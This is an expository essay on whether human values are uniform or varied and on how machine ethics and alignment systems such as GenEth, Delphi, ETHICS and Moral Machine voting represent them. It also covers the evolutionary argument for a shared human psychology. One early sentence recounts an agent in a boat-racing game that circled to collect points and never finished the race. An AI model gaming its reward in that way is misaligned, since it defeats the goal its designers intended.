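# Are human values uniform or varied? How machine ethics and AI value alignment model them

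## What it means to call human values uniform or varied

Machine ethics and AI value alignment are fields of research on how to make machines act in ways that people can accept. Both rely on some model of what people value and what moves them to act. A researcher who builds such a model has to decide, openly or by default, whether everyone has the same values and whether the things one person cares about are all of one kind.

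Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, describe machine ethics as the effort to ensure that machines behave acceptably toward their human users, and perhaps toward other machines. They distinguish it from computer ethics, which has mostly dealt with how people use computers. They also give an example, in a limited domain, of a machine that abstracts an ethical principle from examples of correct ethical judgments and then acts on it. Machine ethics requires choosing an ethical theory and implementing it in a machine, and Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) call both steps challenging in their survey, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the field's main concern is building systems that "uphold the ethical values of the society in which they are embedded". This wording presupposes that a society has one set of ethical values.

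Value alignment is the task of making AI systems, especially powerful ones, act in keeping with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) divides it into a technical part, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which values, if any, to encode. The technical part is hard even for simple goals. Gabriel describes an agent that was rewarded in training for a high score in a boat-racing game and went in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. On the normative part, LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the usual definition of alignment does not specify which values, or whose, a system should match. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read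 94 alignment papers and found that most never define "values".

### The basic terms

A value is something that a person treats as worth pursuing, protecting or honouring, and uses to judge actions and outcomes. Psychologists use the word similarly and, according to *Psychology and Value*, most researchers in the field take values to be abstract motivational goals that transcend situations. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work, in sport, in politics and with strangers. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) adds that values are tied to feelings and serve as standards for choosing. Philosophers also use "value" for what is good whether or not anyone thinks so. In Gabriel's view, an AI system would in practice have to align with people's beliefs about value, whatever the truth about value itself. The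 question here is whether those beliefs differ from person to person.

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person may state or may show by choosing. A woman who spends Sunday visiting her father when she could have stayed at home shows that she prefers visiting. The value behind this preference may be love for her father or a sense of family duty, but she would show the same preference if she went only to avoid her sister's criticism. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes models built on preferences for recording what a person chose but not why.

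Motivation is a broader term that covers whatever moves a person to act at a given moment, including values, hunger, habit, fear and tiredness. The woman may sincerely believe she ought to visit and still stay in bed.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose seeing her father gets 10, a quiet day at home gets 6, and a day stuck at a railway station gets 0. If the trains run with probability *p*, setting out has an expected utility of 10 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or 10*p*, which is the average of the scores weighted by their chances. A goal-maximising agent is an idealised agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility under one fixed utility function. With these numbers, it sets out when *p* is above 0.6 and stays at home when *p* is below 0.6. The calculation is the same whether the 10 stands for love, duty or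 dread of the sister. People disagree about whether one such function can represent everything a real person cares about.

Engineers who train language models use something similar to a utility function, called a reward model. They show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train the reward model to give higher scores to the outputs people picked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to score well on the reward model. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained this way, annotators had to consider whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that the training turned their feedback into a single reward signal.

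### Four questions inside one phrase

Both words in "human values" are ambiguous. Gabriel lists six things that an AI system might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. People have at times meant each of these when they spoke of aligning AI with us. The six can differ in ordinary cases. Suppose a smoker tells an AI assistant to order cigarettes. That is his instruction, and he presumably intends to get only a packet or two. His past purchases reveal a preference for smoking. He might prefer to stop if he had all the facts and thought clearly, and stopping is in his interest either way. By his own values, or his society's, the choice may still be his to make.

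According to the forum post *Don’t use the phrase “human values”*, "human" could refer to the speaker, any one individual, most people, certain people, or people as they will be in the future or after reflection. The post also criticizes writers for using the phrase to slip in an assumption they have not argued for, such as that most people already value the same things, or that they would if they had enough time, intelligence and information.

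A reply, *the ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug*, defends the vagueness. It says that newcomers to alignment want to argue at once about which values a machine should have, when the central problem is how to point a mind at any goal. A vague term keeps attention on that problem. This defence assumes that engineers can solve the pointing problem first and choose the values later. Gabriel calls that assumption the "simple thesis" and doubts it, because the methods engineers use to build a system may limit which values they can encode in it.

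A writer who says "human values" and leaves it there may be taking a position on any of four questions:

- Do people differ from one another? Different persons, groups or cultures may hold different values, or hold the same ones and weigh them differently.
- Does one person hold several kinds of value? Value monists think that all value reduces to one kind, such as happiness. Value pluralists think that there are several irreducible kinds; Smart and colleagues give love, knowledge, piety and justice as candidates. In psychological terms, the issue is whether one person's values work differently from each other in learning, trade-offs and decisions.
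- Do values change over time, within a life or across generations?
- Would differences survive reflection, or would people come to agree if they knew more and thought longer? Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), on which an AI would act on what humanity's idealised wishes agree on, depends heavily on the answer.

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Everyone in a village could hold the same values with the same weights, yet each villager could hold at least two kinds of value, one they would trade away and one they would not. Each might give up an evening's music for some extra sleep, for example, but refuse to leave a dead relative unburied for any sum of money. Conversely, two hermits could each have a single kind of value and still differ completely, if one cared only for pleasure and the other only for knowledge.

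Change over time is also only loosely related to the other kinds of variation. A whole town may come to accept divorce over thirty years, with everyone's views changing together, so that its people agree with one another at the start and at the end. Two neighbours may disagree about the death penalty at twenty and still disagree, in the same terms, at eighty. Values can also change without reflection. Edelman and colleagues distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on further thought from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. The townspeople may have reasoned their way to the new view of divorce, or they may just have got used to it by watching television.

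Reflection could remove differences or create them. If two citizens disagree about a vaccine mandate only because one has the wrong figures for side effects, they would agree once both had the right ones. Two other people may both refuse to eat dog out of habit, but after thinking it through, one might conclude that people should eat no animals at all, and the other that eating dog is as acceptable as eating pig. So even where people agree today, it makes sense to ask whether they would still agree after reflection.

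### Two ways in which agreement misleads

Suppose two parents each hold the value "my child first", and the good local school has one place left. They describe what matters most to them in the same words, but "my child" means Anna for one parent and Ben for the other. One parent's utility function rises with Anna's prospects and the other's with Ben's, so they rank the two possible outcomes in opposite order. Many common values refer to the person who holds them in this way, such as "my safety", "my family" and "my country". People can share such values exactly and still come into conflict whenever there is not enough for everyone. By contrast, two people who share the value "every child should have a decent school" want the same state of the world, although they may disagree about how to reach it.

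The other trouble is that people can share a label for a value but apply it in opposite ways. Two voters may both sincerely value fairness in taxation, yet one wants a single flat rate because she thinks it fair that people keep what they have earned, while the other wants rates that rise with income because he thinks it fair that people pay what they can afford. A pollster who asked them only how much fairness matters would record perfect agreement.

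Even if the voters mean exactly the same thing by "fair," they might disagree about how high tax rates affect wages or how to weigh fairness against economic growth. Better information might settle the question about wages, but it would not by itself settle how much growth to give up for fairness.

How much people's values overlap depends on how finely one distinguishes those values. A speaker in the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes three people who all choose to be honest. One considers whether he can fully endorse what he is saying, another considers whether listeners might take her words to mean something stronger than she intends, and a third backs up statements with rigorous methods. The speaker counts these as three different values, but someone else could count them as one value practised in three ways. People use the word "values" even more loosely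 in politics. Joe Edelman, first author of *Full-Stack Alignment*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that one common use of the word is for banner terms, such as equality and diversity, that people use to fight political fights.

### Barnett's three readings

In a forum comment, Matthew Barnett uses the ambiguity of "human values" to attack an argument that he thinks drives many people's fears about AI. The argument is that humans broadly share something called human values, that it would be catastrophic if AI systems lacked these values, and that the values are an extremely narrow target, so getting AI systems to hit it takes exceptional effort. Barnett distinguishes three possible meanings of the phrase and argues that, under each meaning, one of the premises fails.

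"Human values" could mean the objectives that individuals pursue in their own lives, such as wealth, status and happiness, usually for themselves or for family and friends. Barnett says humans do not share values in this sense. There are only some eight billion separate sets of preferences, and every birth adds another. An odd consequence, he says, is that the passage of time alone would count as a catastrophe, because almost everyone alive a hundred years ago is now dead and the human values of that time have almost entirely vanished with them.

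The phrase could also mean the laws, institutions and social norms that let people with different ends get along. Barnett accepts that humans share these rules but denies that they are a narrow target, because rules against murder and theft seem to him natural ideas that many different civilisations, even alien ones, might arrive at. A commenter objected that such rules protect only those who count as persons. The rule against murder has never applied to animals, and AI systems might apply it to one another but not to humans. Barnett replied that AI systems will learn from human data and take up roles in a human economy, so they will probably inherit human legal concepts, under which humans are already persons.

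"Human values" could also mean culture, the ways societies have differed in language, taste and style. Barnett does not see why a change in these would be literally catastrophic. Such a change might be catastrophic if it upset laws and institutions, but then the speaker is again talking about the rules for getting along.

Whether the picture of eight billion separate sets shows that human values vary depends on how we count them. The objectives Barnett has in mind are largely self-referring, such as my wealth, my status, or my family's happiness. There are billions of sets if we count the outcomes people want, but possibly far fewer if we count the patterns those wants follow, since two people who each want wealth for themselves follow the same pattern.

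A developer who takes "human values" to mean the rules people have in common can write one specification and hold every copy of a system to it, while a developer who takes it to mean billions of separate sets of values has to decide whose preferences a system serves and what it should do when two users want incompatible things. LaCroix thinks any claim that a system is aligned raises the questions of for whom, to what degree, and by what standard. Nobody can answer those questions until the developer has chosen a meaning.

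## How machine ethics and alignment research represent human values

Developers seldom say which meaning of "human values" they have chosen, but readers can usually infer it from whose judgments the developers collect and what they do when those judgments conflict. Most of the systems below date from before 2025 and are now of historical interest, though researchers still use some of the data.

### Duties learned from ethicists

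Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson based their systems on the moral theory of the twentieth-century British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. Each duty binds unless a weightier one overrides it in a particular case, and no single principle, such as maximising total happiness, can replace them all. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), the Andersons' program MedEthEx gave advice on medical dilemmas, while EthEl, for eldercare, reminded patients to take their medication. GenEth, from 2014, let ethicists work out principles for any domain through a dialogue with the program.

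An ethicist using GenEth describes a case as a choice between two actions and scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. Suppose a patient refuses a drug, and a care robot can either accept the refusal or notify a doctor. Accepting might score +1 for respecting autonomy and −1 for preventing harm, while notifying might score −1 for autonomy and +1 for harm. Notifying is then 2 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy. The ethicist also states which action is right. The program derives a general rule from a set of such cases by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a rule to fit given examples. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) explains that GenEth's rule consists of lower bounds on the differences in score. The bounds start as low as possible, so at first any action counts as preferable to any other,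 and the program raises them until the rule fits every case. The result might be "prefer an action that is at least 2 points better on harm, unless it is more than 3 points worse on autonomy".

The finished rule can sort a list of actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how the Andersons and a colleague connected GenEth to a Nao robot simulator, where it chose among six actions, including recharging, reminding a patient about medication and alerting an overseer.

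This design allows for several kinds of value within a person, since it scores each duty separately and its rule need not add up the scores, but it does not allow for variation across people. GenEth learns from cases in which ethicists already agree on the relevant features, the scores and the better action. If two ethicists give the same scores, but one would call the doctor and the other would respect the refusal, no consistent rule can fit both verdicts.

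The Andersons chose this restriction deliberately. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they describe learning from applied ethicists' examples "where the correct action is clear", and they point out that many ethical dilemmas are not contentious matters of life and death. They also think evolution has biased humans toward themselves and their own group, and that a machine without this bias could be more ethical than people. So GenEth represents an expert consensus, which may differ from what the patients value.

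Researchers still use conflicts between duties, now to train language models. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used a language model to extract 185 candidate dilemmas from four classical works, and a logic solver to check that an agent could fulfil either duty but not both. 156 dilemmas passed, and the researchers posed each one under five ethical theories, from Kant's to care ethics, to make 780 training prompts. Unlike GenEth's method, which needs one correct answer per case, this one assumes that different theories will support different answers.

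### A model for each voter

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes combining the opinions of ordinary people, because ethicists have debated principles for centuries without settling them. The paper uses data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes fail. The data include about 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million visitors, or about 14 per visitor.

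The system learns a separate model for each voter from these choices. Each model scores an outcome by its features, such as the number and ages of the victims, and assumes that the utility a voter assigns to an outcome varies randomly around a typical value. The system then merges these models into one summary model. When the car faces a dilemma that neither braking nor the law can resolve, the system uses the summary model to estimate how voters would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

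Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for models of this type, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose by gaining support will always include among its winners the option with the highest typical utility in the summary model. The car can therefore choose that option without holding a vote, so the design maximises a single utility function even though it starts with 1.3 million models of different people.

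The proof works because the summary model represents disagreement as scatter around one common order. The paper includes an example of a society divided into camps, which does not fit this pattern. Half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Under the Borda count, an option gets a point for each option ranked below it, so for every pair of opposed voters x gets 6 points and y gets 5. Removing u and v, which nobody ranked first, changes the winner, because y then gets 3 points and x gets 2. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their model never produces such a reversal under the Borda count. They present this as an advantage because it keeps the car's choices consistent, but it also means the model cannot represent this divided society.

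Conitzer and colleagues argue that a pooled system may be morally better than any individual because people's idiosyncratic moral mistakes cancel out. This supports pooling when disagreements come from such mistakes. But if one voter would spare the young before the old and another thinks age is irrelevant, it is not obvious that either is mistaken, and pooling gives an answer in between that both may reject.

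A score learned from people's choices can also misrepresent how strongly they feel. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of kidney patient, and turned the answers into weights for breaking ties in a kidney exchange. Noothigattu and colleagues object that even if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the young patient does not necessarily have nine times the value to society.

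Later researchers called this approach "virtual democracy" and restored some of the differences between respondents. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports that grouping Moral Machine respondents by country made predictions more accurate, perhaps because of cultural similarities. Its experiments had the country models vote on a series of decisions about which they strongly disagreed, and compared the results with choosing the combined model's top-ranked option each time. The paper warns against using such models to automate moral reasoning without much more testing.

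### Collections of agreed cases

Language models created a demand for large collections of everyday moral judgments. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) released ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. To score well, a model has to predict, for example, that most people accept picking up a penny from the street but not taking cash from a wallet found there. Hendrycks and colleagues included several ethical theories because people support different ones, and they thought it simplistic to reduce machine ethics to one.

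The values in ETHICS are "shared" because the researchers removed cases on which people disagreed. For justice, duty and the short commonsense cases, five workers relabelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the narrator was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and dropped highly political or sexual stories. A model with a high score on ETHICS has learned what English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain say about cases they find easy, but the dataset cannot be used to estimate how often they find cases easy.

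The same problem affects a comparison with India. Ten Indian workers relabelled each short commonsense case in the test set, and their majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings, in which case the true agreement was higher. But the Indian workers saw only cases that had passed the filter, so the figure doesn't measure how far Indians and Americans agree in general.

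Hendrycks and colleagues kept a separate set of about 1,000 contested stories, on which Reddit users had split roughly evenly, and tested whether models could tell them from clear ones. Three models scored between 56% and 69%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The models could often predict a common verdict but were poor at recognizing when there wasn't one. The researchers called their work a first step and wanted later systems to implement "more diverse and individualized values". *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still uses ETHICS as test material, along with the data behind Delphi.

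### Delphi and the charge of a single verdict

Delphi was a language model that made moral judgments about situations users typed in. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments that includes part of ETHICS. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples it had not seen, its judgments matched the crowd's labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model.

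*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) responds to the first version of the Delphi paper. It describes a contest that Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox had one weight and someone could check it. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way. The average moral judgment often reflects the majority's view, and in parts of Europe the majority holds discriminatory views about Roma people. They add that societies revise their morals through open dissent, as happened with slavery, and that people can't argue with a statistical average.

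Talat and colleagues also find a contradiction in the project's aims. Jiang and colleagues described their data as diverse. Diverse judgments are welcome in a survey of opinion, where conflict is expected, but a system that must give a verdict cannot reflect conflicting judgments without contradicting itself, so the diversity either disappears or does harm. Talat and colleagues also doubt that the data were very diverse, since the available information on the annotators suggests that most were white and North American.

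In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi describes what people think rather than prescribing what anyone should do. They compared it to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions around the world since 1981 without endorsing them. They opposed using Delphi to make real decisions. They defended its omission of some views by arguing that no system can represent every viewpoint at once, and that even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights excludes the opinions of people who support slavery.

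Comparing Delphi to a survey is a fair response to the criticism that it is prescriptive, but it does not help much with the criticism that it gives only one verdict. The World Values Survey breaks its results down by country or region, which shows that people differ, whereas a person who asked Delphi a question got one answer. Delphi could classify an action as "discretionary", meaning up to the individual, but that is also a verdict, since people who believe that eating meat is wrong do not think it is up to the individual. Delphi could also consider location if the user mentioned it. It rated greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it wrongly accepted the same greeting in Qatar and eating with the left hand in India. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi mainly reflects the 21st-century United States.

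The researchers trained Delphi+, an improved version of Delphi, on additional data covering 78,131 queries from the public. At least three annotators judged each query, and the researchers kept differing labels in the training data, but Delphi+ still gave one answer to each query.

Jiang and colleagues did not always defer to annotators, either. For equal rights, they decided the correct answer in advance. They tested Delphi on whether each of 213 social groups should have each of 38 human rights, and counted any answer that denied a right as an error. The error rate was 1.3% for Delphi and 0.68% for Delphi+.

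### Russell's model for each person

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. A machine could learn a separate predictive model for each of the billions of people alive, and Russell explicitly denies that his proposal means installing one ideal set of values.

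Noothigattu and colleagues also began with a model of each person, but merged the models before the car had to handle any dilemmas. Russell's machine would keep each person's model separate, so it could serve a vegetarian and a hunter differently. It would still need a rule for cases where the two want incompatible things, and for those Russell leans toward the utilitarian approach of adding up everyone's preferences with equal weight.

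Of the designs discussed here, Russell's allows the most variation across people but less within a person. Russell explains a preference by asking the reader to imagine watching two films of possible future lives and choosing between them. The choice reflects everything the viewer cares about, including duties, pleasures and other people's welfare, but the model uses only the resulting ranking. Whether a person's values always produce such a ranking is a separate dispute.

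### A review of 94 papers

In an August 2026 review, Smart and colleagues examined which assumptions about values are common in the alignment literature. They started with four heavily cited papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the authors read each paper and answered a list of questions about it, such as whether it treats values as measurable and whether it treats them as fixed.

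Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the papers they reviewed neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% based values on principles. The review classed 90% of the papers as treating values as measurable and 53% as treating them as static. In 91%, the researchers named no particular group of humans whose values a system should follow. Some kind of utility maximisation appeared in 87%. Smart and colleagues also noticed a trend toward replacing people entirely with language models or simulated humans, because human annotators cost too much or take too long.

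These percentages depend on annotators interpreting the papers the same way, and often they did not. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the 15 rows of their reliability table average about 70%. Agreement ranged from 89% on whether a paper treats values as measurable to 51% on whether it treats them as static.

To show how much disagreement between annotators matters, the last column below gives a rough calculation of the lowest possible share of papers on which both annotators gave the answer in question. It is the reported share minus half the rate of disagreement, because when two annotators disagree about a paper, at most one of them can have given that answer. This calculation is not from the review, and it assumes that the reported figures pool both annotators' answers.

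| Finding | Reported share | Agreement between annotators | Lowest share on which both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| Names no group of humans | 91% | 80% | 81% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 79% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in | 82% | 86% | 75% |
| Does not define values | 79% | 75% | 67% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 29% |

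All but the last finding would still describe a clear majority of the sample. Even so, agreement can be high by chance when one answer is very common. Two annotators who each ticked "measurable" at random for nine in ten papers would agree on 82% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is at most 0.43 in the table, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The annotators had also written the questions and formed a hypothesis about the field beforehand, so they may sometimes have agreed because they expected the same thing.

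The annotators agreed in only 54% of cases on whether a paper assumes value monism or value pluralism. Schwartz's psychological theory shows why the distinction is hard to apply. Smart and colleagues call it ultimately monist because a person settles conflicts between values by ranking their importance, but someone else could reasonably call it pluralist because it has a fixed set of several basic values. Their claim that the field is committed to seeing values as monist and static rests mostly on the argument that anyone who optimises preferences as economists do must hold such beliefs. The annotations give the claim little support. An engineer might also use a single score for convenience, without believing that people care about only one kind of thing.

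Two of the review's figures cannot both be right. The review states that only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of human raters, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have had human raters, which is more than the whole sample.

The choice of papers also limits what the results show. The seeds include *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and the InstructGPT paper, both of which use RLHF. Papers that cite these are likely to use preferences too, and Smart and colleagues note that utility maximisation is built into RLHF. The 82% and 87% figures are therefore good evidence about research that builds on RLHF, but they may overstate the role of preferences in alignment as a whole. Sorting by citations favours older papers, and stopping in 2024 leaves out most of what the review calls the "pluralist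 turn", the recent effort to accommodate diverse values. The sample also excludes the Andersons' systems because they predate 2016.

The best-supported findings are that researchers in this tradition, up to 2024, mostly worked with preferences, left "values" undefined and did not specify whose values they meant. Smart and colleagues take this last omission as a sign that the field assumes values are universal, but the papers they quote suggest more than one explanation. Leike and colleagues left the choice of values to whoever supplies the feedback, claiming in 2018 that their method was agnostic about ethical paradigms and could work with any user's preferences, given enough feedback. Burns and colleagues postponed the choice, writing in 2023 that they did not need to solve hard questions about human values before aligning a model well enough to avoid catastrophe. The InstructGPT researchers,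 whose paper was one of the four seeds, stated that they had aligned their model to a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values.

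## The argument that all humans share one psychology of value

A developer might argue that all humans have the same evolved mind, so it hardly matters whose values the developer uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the premise that humans share one psychology in a short essay of June 2008, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) had already worked out the biology in more detail in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. The argument is based on how genes build organs and doesn't depend on surveys of what people value.

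### From genes to a common design

An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped its owners, or their relatives, to reproduce. Simple adaptations, such as the ability of some adults to digest milk, can depend on a single gene. Complex ones need hundreds or thousands of genes, and Tooby and Cosmides expect mental mechanisms to need that many, just as bodily organs do. They note that in artificial intelligence research, even moving half a dozen blocks around took very complicated procedures.

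The parts of a complex adaptation also depend on one another. A mechanic can fit a radiator hose of a different colour without affecting a car's engine, but a part with a radically different design will stop the engine unless the mechanic changes the other parts to match.

Sexual reproduction breaks up any large set of genes that only some people carry, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. Yudkowsky imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried independently by 10% of people. Only one person in a million has all six (0.1⁶), and if that person has one copy of each, the chance of passing all six to a given child is one in 64. Natural selection can hardly favour any of the genes, since only one carrier in 100,000 has the other five. The full set becomes common only when each gene is close to universal. If 50% of people carry each gene, 1.6% have all six,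 and if 99% carry each gene, 94% do.

Complex adaptations must therefore evolve gene by gene. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself, then gene B spreads because it improves on A, and so on. Yudkowsky concludes that complex adaptations must be universal in a sexually reproducing species, apart from mutations that break them. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

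He also claims that A must be nearly universal before selection for B becomes substantial. A commenter objected that B can spread when only 20% of the population has A, as long as B does no harm without A. If B raises reproductive success by 5% in carriers of A, its average advantage across the population is 1%. The objection is sound for two genes, but it weakens quickly as the number of genes involved grows. A gene that needs five others, each carried by 20% of the population, gets on average only 1/3,125 of its full advantage.

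The differences between men and women are a smaller exception to a single human design than they seem. Men carry nearly all the genes for building a uterus, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between two developmental programmes that everyone has.

The argument also has to account for the large amount of genetic variation between people. Tooby and Cosmides estimate that people share more than 99.99% of their DNA sequence. The geneticist David Reich (2023) gives a difference about every thousand letters, or some three million across the genome, which is at least ten times as much variation. Tooby and Cosmides explain most of the variation by disease. A parasite that has adapted to one person's proteins can easily infect anyone with the same proteins, so being chemically different from one's neighbours gives some protection. They compare people to three houses with the same floor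 plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the other two, but all three have the same rooms.

### Shared machinery and different objects

Tooby and Cosmides distinguish a person's innate psychology, the evolved mechanisms, from the manifest psychology that those mechanisms produce in particular circumstances. Their main example is sexual jealousy. They think everyone has a mechanism for detecting and responding to a partner's infidelity, but someone whose partners have never given cause for suspicion may never feel jealous, while someone whose partner has a long affair may be jealous for years. The philosopher David Buller likewise summarises the position as the view that one evolved psychology produces individual and cultural differences when it receives different inputs.

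The genetic argument is therefore evidence that humans share psychological machinery, but it is little evidence that they share the content of their values. Yudkowsky's own example fits this reading, since he notes that anthropologists who found a new tribe would not bother to report that its members tell stories, though they might record which stories.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong used an imaginary machine called a "something maximiser" to illustrate how identical machines can value different things. Each one tries to make as many copies as possible of whatever object it is given. If one is given a paperclip and another a pencil, they will compete for the same metal and wood, even though their hardware is identical. There is no general answer to what something maximisers value, because it depends on the object each one is given. The commenter suspected that experience sets some human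 values in the same way, perhaps permanently.

People do have mechanisms of this type. Children nearly everywhere become attached to whoever looks after them, so a common mechanism gives each child a different person to love. But human mechanisms are much more restrictive than the something maximiser. Tooby and Cosmides observe that diet can turn a female ant into a worker or a queen, but not into a dog. The smell of excrement attracts dung flies but repels humans. A child could grow up to revere many different gods or football clubs, but would be unlikely to grow up wanting to smell sewage. How restrictive the mechanisms are determines how far people's values can diverge, and we can't work that out from the arithmetic about six genes.

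In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (August 2008), Yudkowsky imagines a disagreement between Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong, and Sally, who thinks it is permissible. He regards Bob's morality as something like a long calculation that Bob has not finished, so Bob can be mistaken about its result. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can sense, or a religious upbringing that he now rejects may still be biasing his judgment. Sally can then tell Bob that he is wrong by a standard they share. A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser share no such standard, so they have nothing to argue about. Yudkowsky calls it an extreme position to say that a fellow human shares no standard with us, and advises against it.

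This is sensible advice for an argument with a neighbour, because many disputes result from mistakes that people will never find if they give up early. But it is weaker as evidence that Bob and Sally share a standard, because its plausibility comes from the unity of human psychology, and two something maximisers would have that unity too.

A defender of Yudkowsky, in a later rerun of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, replied that people with different goals need not disagree morally. If Bob lives for his family and Sally for athletics, they may still agree that Bob should go to his sister's concert tonight and that Sally should train. The defender thought a real disagreement would be one about justice, and that nobody had shown one. The reply works when Bob and Sally are planning their own evenings, but if their town can afford only a running track or a playground, they will want the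 money spent differently.

### Differences in degree

Tooby and Cosmides accept that people inherit the same psychological mechanisms with different settings. For example, they suppose that everyone has a mechanism for aggression, but some people have a "shorter fuse" because their genes set its threshold lower. They think most such differences are noise, a side effect of the chemical variety that protects against parasites.

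Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled fifty years of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%. Other researchers have estimated the heritability of political attitudes at about 40% and found some heritability in religious belief, moral intuitions and vegetarianism. These findings make it hard to argue that people start out with identical dispositions and differ only because of their experiences.

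Defenders reply that heritability measures differences between people, so it cannot detect what they all share. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, so the number of legs has a heritability of zero, even though genes plainly specify it. On this view, high heritability usually indicates that a trait has been under weak selection, because selection tends to reduce useful variation by making the better gene universal.

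That reply defends the claim that humans share a design, but not the claim that they share values, because people can differ in values by weighing the same concerns differently. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay used the example of pity. Everyone may have the capacity for it, but the amount runs from none to some unknown maximum, so we learn almost nothing about what a given person will do from knowing that the capacity is universal. Two magistrates who both feel pity for a burglar and anger on behalf of his victim may pass very different sentences if one feels more pity and the other more anger. Natural selection may not remove this variation, because both magistrates will probably have about the same number of children.

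Some writers think that such differences could also separate whole populations. In *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), Kaj Sotala reports Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's view that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment, but that minor ones can spread fast and have powerful effects. Tooby and Cosmides had already allowed that the best threshold for anger probably differed somewhat between places, though they expected selection on it to be slow and to need long isolation. They also cited evidence that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups and only 7% between the groups people call races. A stranger's ancestry is therefore unlikely to reveal his values. But these figures are averages over the whole genome, and populations can still differ in a single trait, as they do in milk digestion.

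### Hawks, doves and people without pity

Selection can preserve variation when a type does well because it is rare, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. The standard example has "hawks", who fight over food, and "doves", who retreat from hawks and share with other doves. Suppose the food is worth 4 points and losing a fight costs 10. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, an average of −3. If 40% of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 points, and a dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Hawks do worse than doves when their share rises above 40% and better when it falls below, so the mixture persists.

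Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that human personalities might coexist in this way. Another mentioned a cuttlefish, *Sepia apama*, in which some males get access to mates by passing as females. In answer to such cases, Tooby and Cosmides argue that a complex hawk strategy would need many genes, which reproduction would scatter among the doves. They conclude that everyone must have both strategies, with a single gene or an environmental cue selecting one of them. They expect cues to do this more often, because a gene would fix the strategy at conception, even if it suited the circumstances badly.

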